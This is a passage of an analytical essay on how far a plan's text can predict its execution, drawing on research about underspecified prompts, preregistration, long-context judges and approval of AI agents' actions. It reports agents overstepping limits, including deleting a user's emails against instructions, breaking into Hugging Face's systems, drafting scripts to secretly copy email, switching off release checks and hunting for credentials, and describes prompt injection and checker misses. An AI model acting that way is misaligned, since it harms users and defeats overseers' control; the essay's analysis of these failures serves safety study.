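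A perfect score also doesn't show how an agent handled the choices the plan left open. An agent could navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in order and score 1 on every measure, even if its patch only switched off a security check. The word "patch" permits that as well as a proper repair. Phase fidelity can also be too strict. It lowers an agent's score for running the project's existing tests, which the standard plan neither requires nor forbids, so a run that includes them can still comply with the plan.

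Jia and colleagues had a language model score how well each run followed its plan. The model's score matched a human's in 86% of cases on a three-level scale. The model needed the full record of the run, which doesn't exist yet when a judge decides whether to approve a plan.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails she could archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the instruction was apparently lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, with no sign that it would depart from a limit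 Yue had stated clearly.

SmarterArticles also reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents acted outside the authority their users had given them 19.2% of the time. This rate depends heavily on which situations the researchers chose to test.

In the year's best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Someone who had read only a description of the test would have had little reason to expect a break-in. OpenAI called the actions unintended and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside the company until July 19.

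On October 15, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned of more cases in which AI developers' agents had reached live systems, this time at Indian organisations during research and evaluations. The agency said the agents' actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, The Indian Express). None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the developers found in internal reviews and reported.

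A plan description may leave out limits on what the agent is authorised to do. Breaking into another company's systems is a departure from the plan if the description includes an instruction to stay out of them. But if everyone only assumed that the agent would stay out, comparing its actions with the plan would reveal nothing wrong, because the description didn't forbid the break-in.

Outsiders can't calculate how often this happens from a list of incidents, and the known cases are probably an undercount. By October, OpenAI's list had 19 entries, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later. In one case, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

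In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, so what it wrote was worse than what it did. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but was not sure.

Several US banks have responded to the year's incidents by restricting what their own agents can do. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes banks that limit how long an agent can work, deny it access to passwords and separate it from critical systems.

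## How much of the gap does a more detailed description close?

Instead of restricting the executor, a manager can make the plan description more detailed. Plan D, for example, cuts the hospital's waiting list by a fifth with existing staff, and its four permitted executions are worth +10, +6, −8 and −20. If the manager adds "no one is struck off and no staff leave emergency care", only the extra clinics and the reordered list still fit the description. The next table shows the effect of each half of that addition, assuming the execution is picked uniformly at random from those that remain.

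| Added to plan D | Executions left | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10, +6, −8, −20 | −3 | 141 |
| "No one is struck off" | +10, +6, −20 | −1.3 | 177 |
| "No staff leave emergency care" | +10, +6, −8 | +2.7 | 60 |
| Both | +10, +6 | +8 | 4 |

The full sentence removes nearly all the variance. But a ban on striking people off, by itself, makes the result harder to predict, because it rules out a moderately bad way of carrying out the plan and makes the worst one more likely.

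Many other additions would not change the variance. The manager could set a start date, choose new software for the list, and promise the board a monthly report, and all four executions would still fit, with the same values. Because the variance depends on which choices the description settles, even a forty-page version would leave it at 141 if the new details didn't make one execution more likely than another.

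The value of settling one choice is the average variance that the answer removes. This can be calculated with the law of total variance, using the answer in place of the plan description. If the judge asks whether staff will leave emergency care, "yes" means −20 and "no" means an average of 2.7, so the answer removes about 96 of the total variance of 141. Asking whether the office will strike anyone off removes only about 8, and asking about the start date removes nothing.

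A judge with time for one question should therefore ask about emergency care. But to work this out, the judge needs a rough list of the ways the plan could be carried out and the value of each, which the text doesn't include.

### What models do without being told

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models meet requirements that their instructions, or prompts, leave out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. In the main experiment, each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and a script or a second language model checked the outputs against all 20.

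Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. In 41.1% of cases, though, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. A person who tests a few examples can easily miss that a travel adviser never mentions visas if none of the examples involves a trip abroad.

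Prompt writers don't seem to be good at recognizing which requirements they need to state. When requirements from prompts already in use were left unstated, the models still guessed 65.2% of them. Much of what those writers specified would have happened anyway, so specifying it reduced the range of permitted executions but changed little about what the models did.

Leaving out whatever the executor does by default is risky because defaults change. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. With a newer version, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the figure for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that a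 reader could skim, and someone who had approved the prompt before the update could not detect the change by rereading it.

These models are now old, and stronger ones guessed more of the requirements, so the 41.1% is probably too low for current systems. The guesses can still change from one model to the next, because a better model can have different defaults. The study also counts every requirement equally, although forgetting a visa, which can ruin a holiday, is more serious than a clumsy layout.

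Models also follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt lists many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% of requirements when the prompt listed nineteen. Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that tried different selections of requirements, measured how well the outputs met all twenty, and kept the best selection. With the weaker Llama model, this raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and cut the length of the prompts by nearly half. The program identified which details mattered by running the prompts on thirty examples for each task, which a judge who has only the text cannot do.

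### Forms for filing a plan

Scientists can learn from earlier studies which choices matter and put those choices on a form. In *preregistration*, researchers file the plan for a study before they see its results, so that they can't later pick whichever analysis supports their hypothesis. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, listed 34 choices that a researcher could exploit this way. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, used 29 of them to compare 53 plans on a nearly free-form template with 52 on a structured, 26-question form.

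Each plan received a score from 0 to 3 for each choice. For outliers, the extreme data points that researchers sometimes exclude, a plan scored 0 if it did not mention them and 1 if it mentioned them too vaguely for someone else to apply the rule. It scored 2 if another researcher could reproduce both the definition of an outlier and the way of dealing with it, and 3 if it also ruled out doing anything else.

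The median plan averaged 0.81 on the structured form and 0.57 on the free-form template. A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen free-form plan about three times in four, but the best plan in the sample averaged only 1.47.

The form helped most with choices it had a question about. Scores for the standard of statistical proof rose from 0.17 to 1.08, and scores for handling missing data rose from 0.19 to 0.76. The form had no question about statistical software, where the scores were 0.08 and 0.13. A form can apply lessons from many earlier studies to a new plan, but it doesn't help much with choices its designers left out.

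The scores are low partly because the scale is strict. Every plan got 0 for preventing a switch to a different main outcome, because only an explicit promise not to switch would have earned points. Bakker and colleagues accept that filing a plan arguably implies such a promise. But they point out that when a plan has no rule for outliers, a reader can't tell whether the researchers will keep them all or decide after seeing the data.

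Two people independently counted the hypotheses in each plan and agreed on the number only 14% of the time. The structured form did not help. A sentence might name several outcomes without making clear whether the researchers meant to test them together or separately. If readers can't agree on how many claims a study will test, it is hard to say what they would be approving.

The researchers chose their own format, so more careful planners may have chosen the structured form. Staff had also checked those forms for completeness. The scores measure how tightly a text restricts the researchers and don't show whether the results would vary less. Bakker and colleagues also preregistered their own study and revised the plan until a colleague gave it full marks. They still had to depart from it because one sampled plan turned out to be withdrawn and their first draw contained too few eligible free-form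 plans.

More detailed instructions don't always make results more similar. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of the same policy three times, with more of the work decided for them each time. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points when the teams had few constraints and 4.0 when they had to use a shared research design. A shared design can fail to make results more similar because it leaves other important choices open, such as how to clean the data, or because teams don't follow it.

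### When the recorded choices explain little

Comparing many past executions of one brief might help identify the important choices. Breznau and colleagues tried this with the 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They checked the teams' code and examined 1,261 statistical models, no two of which were identical. They then identified 166 team decisions and characteristics that might explain the differences, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams shared. These included how a team measured immigration, which countries it used, and what its members believed beforehand.

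The recorded features of the research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. Adding the researchers' characteristics and the groups the organisers had assigned them to still left 95.2% unexplained.

As Engzell objected, the headline figure mixes differences between teams with differences among the models each team ran (17.5 on average). The differences between teams are more relevant to a judge who wants to know how much depends on who carries out the brief, and 82.4% of those remained unexplained. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke defended the design by arguing that social scientists commonly have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. A judge of a research brief has roughly the same information.

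Breznau and colleagues think the unexplained variation comes from decisions so small that researchers don't notice making them. Some of it probably does. But they also simulated 2,304 models by combining possible choices, and in those models 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. The choices and the data completely determine the results of such a simulation, so a complete account of the choices should explain all of the variance. The low figure suggests that their method missed much of the effect of choices in combination. They did look for such effects, but 87 sets of team results were too few to estimate many at once.

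In plan D, too, the effect of a clause depends on the other clauses. The ban on striking people off raises the variance from 141 to 177 by itself, but lowers it from 60 to 4 when the emergency staff also have to stay where they are. A judge who scored each clause separately and added up the scores would misjudge their combined effect.

Knowing more about the teams might not have helped either. The original study found no clear link between researchers' beliefs and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later reported that teams in the same experiment that favoured immigration tended to find it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and that the difference came from their design choices. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that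 this result depends on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it.

Other briefs have a single important gap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, one choice accounted for nearly all the variance for some of the hypotheses the AI agents tested, so one more sentence in the brief could have removed most of the disagreement. The agents' remaining choices may have been so similar because all the agents ran on one of two related models. It took many executions in both studies to show how much the recorded choices mattered, and someone reading the briefs beforehand would have had little basis for predicting such different answers.

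### A description that leaves nothing open

If the writer of a software plan keeps adding details until no choices remain, the plan becomes a program, even if it's written in English, because a machine could follow it without making any further decisions.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) came close to this conclusion in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He doubted that programming would become easy once machines accepted instructions in ordinary language, as some people hoped, because formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary speech. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way from those languages to a sufficiently well-defined formal system.

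The dispute returned when AI systems became good at writing code. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes spec-driven development as writing a specification first and having AI produce the code from it, though she notes that the term's meaning is still unsettled. In its most demanding form, according to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), people edit the specification and never the code. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends working from structured specifications so that the finished software reflects the original intent.

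Gabriella Gonzalez disagreed in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. Her example was Symphony, a program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification that anyone could give to an agent to build their own version. Much of the specification reads like code. It lists the fields of each record and gives a formula for the delay before each retry, which doubles after every failure up to a maximum of five minutes. Some passages are algorithms in a made-up programming language.

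The specification is one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez asked Anthropic's Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a test task, creating an empty repository. She concluded that a specification precise enough to reliably produce working software has to turn into code or something very like it.

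Her failed attempt is weaker evidence than her examples from the text, because it was one build by one agent, and the faults could be departures from the specification rather than choices it left open. More detail can do little to prevent departures, as her example of YAML shows. Most implementations of this widely used data format still don't follow its specification completely, even though the specification is extremely detailed and has a set of conformance tests.

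The slogan in her title also needs a qualification. "Put these numbers in ascending order" fixes the output for every list and is much shorter than a program that does the sorting. It leaves open the method and the running time, which may not matter to anyone. So a description can settle everything a judge cares about and leave the rest open, if the judge knows what can safely stay open. "Put the patients in order of urgency" doesn't settle who goes first when two patients are equally urgent, though it looks just as complete.

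Supporters of specifications can see this freedom as an advantage. AI Engineer's *The New Code* (2025), a talk by Sean Grove of OpenAI, describes using one specification to produce programs in two languages and documentation. But LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) warns that if everyone generates their own version, there is no standard version to debug or check for security. A judge who approves the specification has approved all of these versions.

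A judge who reads a complete program doesn't have to guess how the executor will settle open choices. If the executor follows the text, that part of the execution gap is zero. The judge still has to work out what the program will do, which can be very hard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The judge also has to predict how the program's actions will affect the world and decide whether those effects are good.

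Suppose the hospital uses a program to manage its waiting list. Every morning, the program calls the twenty patients with the highest urgency scores, breaking ties by date of arrival and then by patient number. A man with a sore knee and a low score will eventually see a doctor if nineteen more urgent patients join the list each day, but he never will if twenty-one do. The number of new patients isn't in the program, so we can't tell from the program alone whether he will be seen.

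A reader could easily approve a plan description without asking questions. Dijkstra warned of a similar problem with programming languages that imitate plain English. He wrote that the familiar words will mislead someone who has to check a program and understands the problem but not programming, and that this person will probably be satisfied once he recognises the problem.

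## What new gaps does added detail open?

Settling who stays in emergency care removed most of the uncertainty in plan D, so a detail can be well worth adding. But every addition gives the judge more to read and the executor more to follow, which can lead either of them to make new errors.

### A response to every finding

The waiting-list program calls twenty patients every morning, whatever happens. Staff at a real clinic would also need to know what to do when a consultant is ill or half the patients don't answer. Executors learn of such problems while carrying out the plan, and a complete plan description would include a response to each.

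Suppose a plan has ten points at which the executor learns something, with three possible findings at each. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten findings. If the best response depends on everything found so far, the plan needs an instruction for every possible sequence of one to ten findings, or 3 + 9 + ... + 59,049 = 88,572 instructions. At one line per instruction and fifty lines a page, they would fill nearly 1,800 pages.

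The text can be much shorter if each response depends only on the latest finding, because thirty rules then cover all 59,049 cases. But reading the thirty rules doesn't show a judge their combined effect. "If a consultant is ill, cancel the least urgent appointments" sounds sensible for one morning, but after ten such mornings, a man with a sore knee may have lost his appointment ten times. The rules leave no choices open, but the judge now has to predict their results, so most of the gap remains in a different form.

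The writer could also cover only the likely findings. If the three findings at each of the ten points have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, a plan that covers only the most likely one will cover every finding in a run 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Adding the second most likely raises this to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This narrows the gap, but the other 40% of runs each include at least one rare finding, and the judge knows little about how the executor would improvise. These figures hold only if the writer thought of every possible finding and the executor follows the plan, which the agents tested earlier did less often when their plans were long.

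### How well judges read long texts

Language models can accept very long inputs, but they don't use them as well as shorter ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. It fell similarly when all the evidence came immediately before the question.

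In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' verdicts with those of experts on texts such as research reports, scientific surveys and stories. The texts averaged about 9,250 tokens (words and word fragments). Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. Chen and colleagues put random guessing between two texts at 50%.

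Judging a story or a medical review well is difficult at any length, so length alone doesn't explain these low scores. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each dataset into four groups by length and compared four strong judges' accuracy across them. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for the surveys, and for checking long chains of reasoning. On another set of reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

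One of their examples seems especially relevant to plans. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with that uncertainty. Qwen3-Max, one of the judges, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A forty-page version of plan D that covers software, start dates and monthly reports could also get a high score from a judge without settling anything about emergency care.

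*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges and sorted one benchmark's items by length. The next table shows the judges' accuracy in percent. Four of them are ordinary language models, and Jev is a *decision model*, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
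| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 |

All five judges did worse at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000, but those groups have only 41 and 59 items, so even Jev's 17-point drop could be chance. The judges also read the same items, so they may all have done worse because the longest ones happened to be harder.

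Subramanian found no clear difference in accuracy between two judges, Jev and GPT-5.6 run without reasoning, on five benchmarks of mostly short answers. On the long items, Jev was about 10 points less accurate. A judge tested only on one-page plans may therefore do much worse on forty-page plans (roughly 25,000 tokens).

A judge can also overlook an important sentence in a long plan, which is unlikely in a short one. Suppose page 31 of the long version of plan D contains the sentence "cover the extra clinics from the emergency rota". That settles the staffing choice and leaves only an execution worth −20. A judge who skims past the sentence pictures the harmless clinics, worth +10, and is wrong by 30 points. This misreading is not one of the four sources of error in the pipe example, because the text settled the choice, the staff followed it, the judge's forecast was right for the clinics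 it pictured, and nobody hid anything.

Added detail therefore narrows the gap only if the judge finds the decisive sentence. If the judge misses it, the hospital is bound to the worst way of carrying out the plan, whereas the vaguer text at least allowed a better one.

### The words inside the details

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The teacher could add a rule explaining what "the same way" means, but the pupil could take that rule in an unexpected way too, because a rule does not determine how it is applied.

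Detail added to clarify a plan can itself need clarifying. If "see urgent patients first" is too vague, the manager can define an urgent patient as one with a pain score of at least seven. The clerk may then wonder whether to use the patient's own score or the nurse's, and whether it should be taken while the patient is resting or walking. The manager can answer both questions, but the answers may need clarifying too.

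Wittgenstein thought people could grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in how they act. Two nurses who trained on the same ward will probably disagree less about a pain score of seven than about the word "urgent". For people like them, each round of definition usually shrinks the gap, and further definition soon becomes a waste of time. The regress of definitions is a practical problem mainly when the executor and the judge learned to use the words differently, which neither may notice until the executor acts.

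Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples of misunderstandings, adapted from the company's incident log. In the first, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the second, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

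A formal plan can avoid some of this ambiguity. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a design called *plan-then-execute*, in which the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls (commands to other software) before reading any outside data. The design protects against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, file or message.

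In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John's address, with the body still to be filled in. A judge can check both calls and the address before anything happens. If someone has planted an instruction in a calendar entry, it can't make the assistant email a stranger or delete a file. But they point out that it can change the body of the email in any way. The judge has therefore approved a message to John without knowing what it will say.

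Turning the list into a program leaves the same gap. The version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give reads the calendar, passes the result to a language model with the instruction "format this data", and emails the output. Someone could read every line and still not know what the email will contain, because the model generates the content when the program runs. A program settles all the open choices only if nothing it calls leaves a choice open.

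The designer can also restrict what may fill a blank. In another design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email the information to the accounts department. A separate language model reads each file and may report only whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself counted as an invoice. This narrows the gap, because a yes-or-no answer has only two possible values, while the body of an email has practically unlimited ones. The restriction also makes the agent less flexible, and the researchers accept that agents built to such designs cannot perform arbitrary tasks.

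### Fixed plans and revised plans

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an agent make its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data and then leave the plan unchanged. This prevents malicious messages from adding actions, but it also prevents honest ones from doing so. If the plan is to email the schedule to John and the calendar contains the note "John left on Friday, send everything to Mary", the assistant will still email it to John.

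The hospital's extra clinics can show what is lost when a plan can't be revised. In a normal month the clinics are worth +10. In one month out of five, a flu outbreak fills the wards, and holding the clinics is worth −20 because it takes staff the wards need. A manager who may revise the plan can postpone the clinics during an outbreak, for a value of 0.

| | Average value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
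| Hold the clinics regardless | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 | 144 |
| Postpone them in an outbreak | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 16 |

Holding to the approved text gives worse and less predictable results. A judge who knows how common outbreaks are can still score the fixed plan correctly at 4. The plan's average execution gap would then be zero, but the hospital would still lose four points by following it. A small average gap means that the judge's score was accurate on average, which doesn't make the plan worth holding to.

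However, a manager who is allowed to revise the plan might revise it badly. Let m be the probability that the manager misuses this freedom, and suppose misuse gives a result of −20 whether or not there is an outbreak. The revisable plan is then worth 8(1 − m) − 20m = 8 − 28m, which is more than 4 only if m is below one in seven. Even a low m is not enough if an outsider can plant false news of an outbreak. A fixed plan therefore does worse than a revisable one when events change what is best to do and the executor can be trusted to recognise genuine news and respond well to it.

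AI agents seem to make some of their worst revisions when a step fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the company's engineering post, one agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials, and another failed a check before releasing software and tried again with the check switched off. All three agents kept the goal and changed the means, as the manager does when postponing the clinics.

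There are also cases on the other side, such as the coding agent that kept changing its patch to satisfy a faulty test its plan had called for. Neither kind of case can be used to estimate m, because people recorded these incidents for being striking. Fixing the text removes the choices an executor might make after approval. But whoever writes the plan must then foresee what the executor will find, so the gap comes from wrong forecasts instead of open choices.

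### Approval one step at a time

A judge who approves each step just before it happens doesn't have to foresee as much. Each description is short, and the judge already knows the latest findings. But the judge never has to decide on the plan as a whole.

Suppose a hospital board rejects any step that adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk of a serious incident. Ten steps that each add 0.9 points would all pass, but the board would have rejected a single plan that added the same 9 points. The board could keep a running total, but then it has to decide when the count starts, and a manager can always restart the count by calling the next step a new project.

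Some risks arise only when steps are combined, as in the refinement paradox. Exporting a list of patients, copying it to a shared folder and opening that folder to the public could each be routine, depending on what is in the folder, but together they publish the patients' names.

People also get used to approving requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and called the result "approval fatigue". In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected 39% of the plans.

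That difference is suggestive, but most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so approving nearly all of them may have been right. Users can also reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted.

An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not why, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Those who met the command late may also have differed in other ways from those who met it early. Anthropic published these results to support an automated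 checker that replaces approval requests. Even so, ordinary users would have to be far more careful than the testers for their approval to provide much protection.

People supervise an agent differently after months of experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance. That could be better supervision, but an interruption comes after the agent has started, which is too late for an action that can't be undone.

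The study also looked at agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people rely on step-by-step approval least for the tasks where an advance description would leave out the most.

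The automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. But in an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checker identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. An earlier approval is itself a short text that leaves choices open, and these approvals accumulate as the checker works step by step.

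Approving a plan in small pieces shrinks the gap between description and execution for each piece. But nobody has judged the risk of the whole sequence, and that risk grows as the approver pays less attention.

### Summaries at several levels

A judge may not need to read everything or approve every command. The proposer could arrange a thousand-line plan under ten headings, each with ten subheadings of ten lines. The judge could then reach any line by reading the ten headings, the ten subheadings under one of them, and the ten lines under one of those, which is thirty lines in all. This would also let the judge see the whole sequence before approving any part of it.

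Research on long inputs gives this idea some support. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes having a model recite the relevant passages before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

But the judge has to choose what to open from the headings alone. The sentence about the emergency rota might sit under "Staffing: no new hires needed", which is true and gives no reason to look further. Whoever writes the heading has to know what the judge would care about to see that it should mention emergency care. Armstrong raised the same problem with summaries of a powerful program's plans.

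The data-processing inequality implies that a summary made only from the full text can't have a larger visible share than that text. The summary can help only by making it easier for the judge to understand what they read, and this benefit has to outweigh the loss of whatever the summary leaves out.

*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges on records of agents carrying out long computer tasks and found that being able to return to any screenshot or action was not enough by itself for the judges to assess the runs correctly. A judge might confirm that the requested output existed but overlook the one action that made the run unacceptable. The judges had the complete record, so their errors came from what they chose to inspect and how they read it.

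Anthropic's engineers faced a similar choice about what their checker should read. When they included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the checker did worse on the actions that exceeded users' authority. They think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. When they included only the commands, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. They settled on the commands and the user's messages, but with these the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up.

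A good selection can work better than the full text, at least for this checker. The engineers found theirs by testing several versions on past actions they already knew were dangerous. Someone summarizing a new kind of plan has no such set of past actions and must guess which of the thousand lines the judge would need.

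## Can a plan be approved safely without describing all of it?

Nobody will ever read a complete description of plan D, so a hospital board that wants a shorter waiting list has to approve an incomplete one. The board can still decide what its approval covers. It could approve the plan only if every way of carrying it out is acceptable. Or it could approve the purpose and leave the method to the manager, approve one action at a time, or start on a scale small enough that it can stop after seeing the results.

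### Approving only what is safe in every case

Under *worst-case approval*, the judge approves a plan only if every permitted execution is acceptable. Suppose the board accepts only executions worth at least −2. Plan E, which sends appointment reminders, passes because its worst permitted execution is worth −1. Plan D fails because its text permits striking off patients (−8) and emptying the emergency department (−20).

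The executor only has to follow the plan as written and doesn't need to share the board's aims. The judge has the harder job of finding the worst execution the text allows, however unlikely it is.

If the board refuses plan D, it treats it like the plan to demolish the hospital. The board could instead *abstain*, saying that the text doesn't give enough information to decide. It would approve a plan if the worst execution is worth at least −2, refuse it if even the best is worth less than −2, and abstain in all other cases. The board would abstain on plan D, and the manager would then win approval by adding that no one is struck off and no staff leave emergency care. The planning programs of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe similarly refine any plan that can't be decided from their two approximate sets.

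Abstention also matters for a language model that predicts idealized approval. Well-informed people who read plan D might answer that it depends on who runs the hospital, and a model that can only output yes or no would misreport that answer.

However, a judge who takes "every permitted execution" literally will abstain on nearly everything. The −1 for plan E was the worst of four listed executions, but a clerk could also send the reminders on postcards with each patient's diagnosis on the front. In practice, worst-case approval covers only the harms that someone has named.

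The board can set limits on those harms and have someone check them while the plan is under way. For example, the extra clinics stop if the average emergency wait passes four hours. Such a check catches both departures from the plan and bad choices about what the plan left open, because it is based on what the staff do.

It also saves some useful plans from rejection. In the earlier case where nine hospitals in ten run extra clinics and the tenth empties its emergency department, plan D is worth 7 on average, but worst-case approval rejects it. If the check stops the tenth hospital when the damage reaches −2, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8. The worst result is then −2, so plan D meets the board's standard.

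Some requirements can't be enforced by any such check. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run and can only halt it can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens". It can't ensure that the man with the sore knee eventually sees a doctor, because he could always be seen later, and halting the clinics wouldn't help him. A check on the average wait can also come too late, since a patient may die before the average changes.

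In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the same approach for AI agents as a "safe envelope" within which the agent may do as it likes. An agent that manages computing loads in a data centre could work this way. But they think the approach suits only well-understood settings, because elsewhere there are usually so many ways to do something that it is hard to draw the envelope around all of them.

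### Approving the purpose

People who hire others rarely insist on safety in every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that such a contract is usually impossible to write, because the parties can't imagine everything that might happen, drafting costs money, and a court can't verify some of the facts. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

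Such contracts still work because they have implied terms. In one example, a worker earns a fixed amount for every box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she would face a bill, a bad reputation or shame. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

Adding a rule about vases would not be enough. The worker should probably let the vase break if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if those patients hold the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions the community around them would condemn, and that count that condemnation against an action, rather than systems with a built-in list of norms. Language models have since made this prediction much easier,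 but an executor must also act on it.

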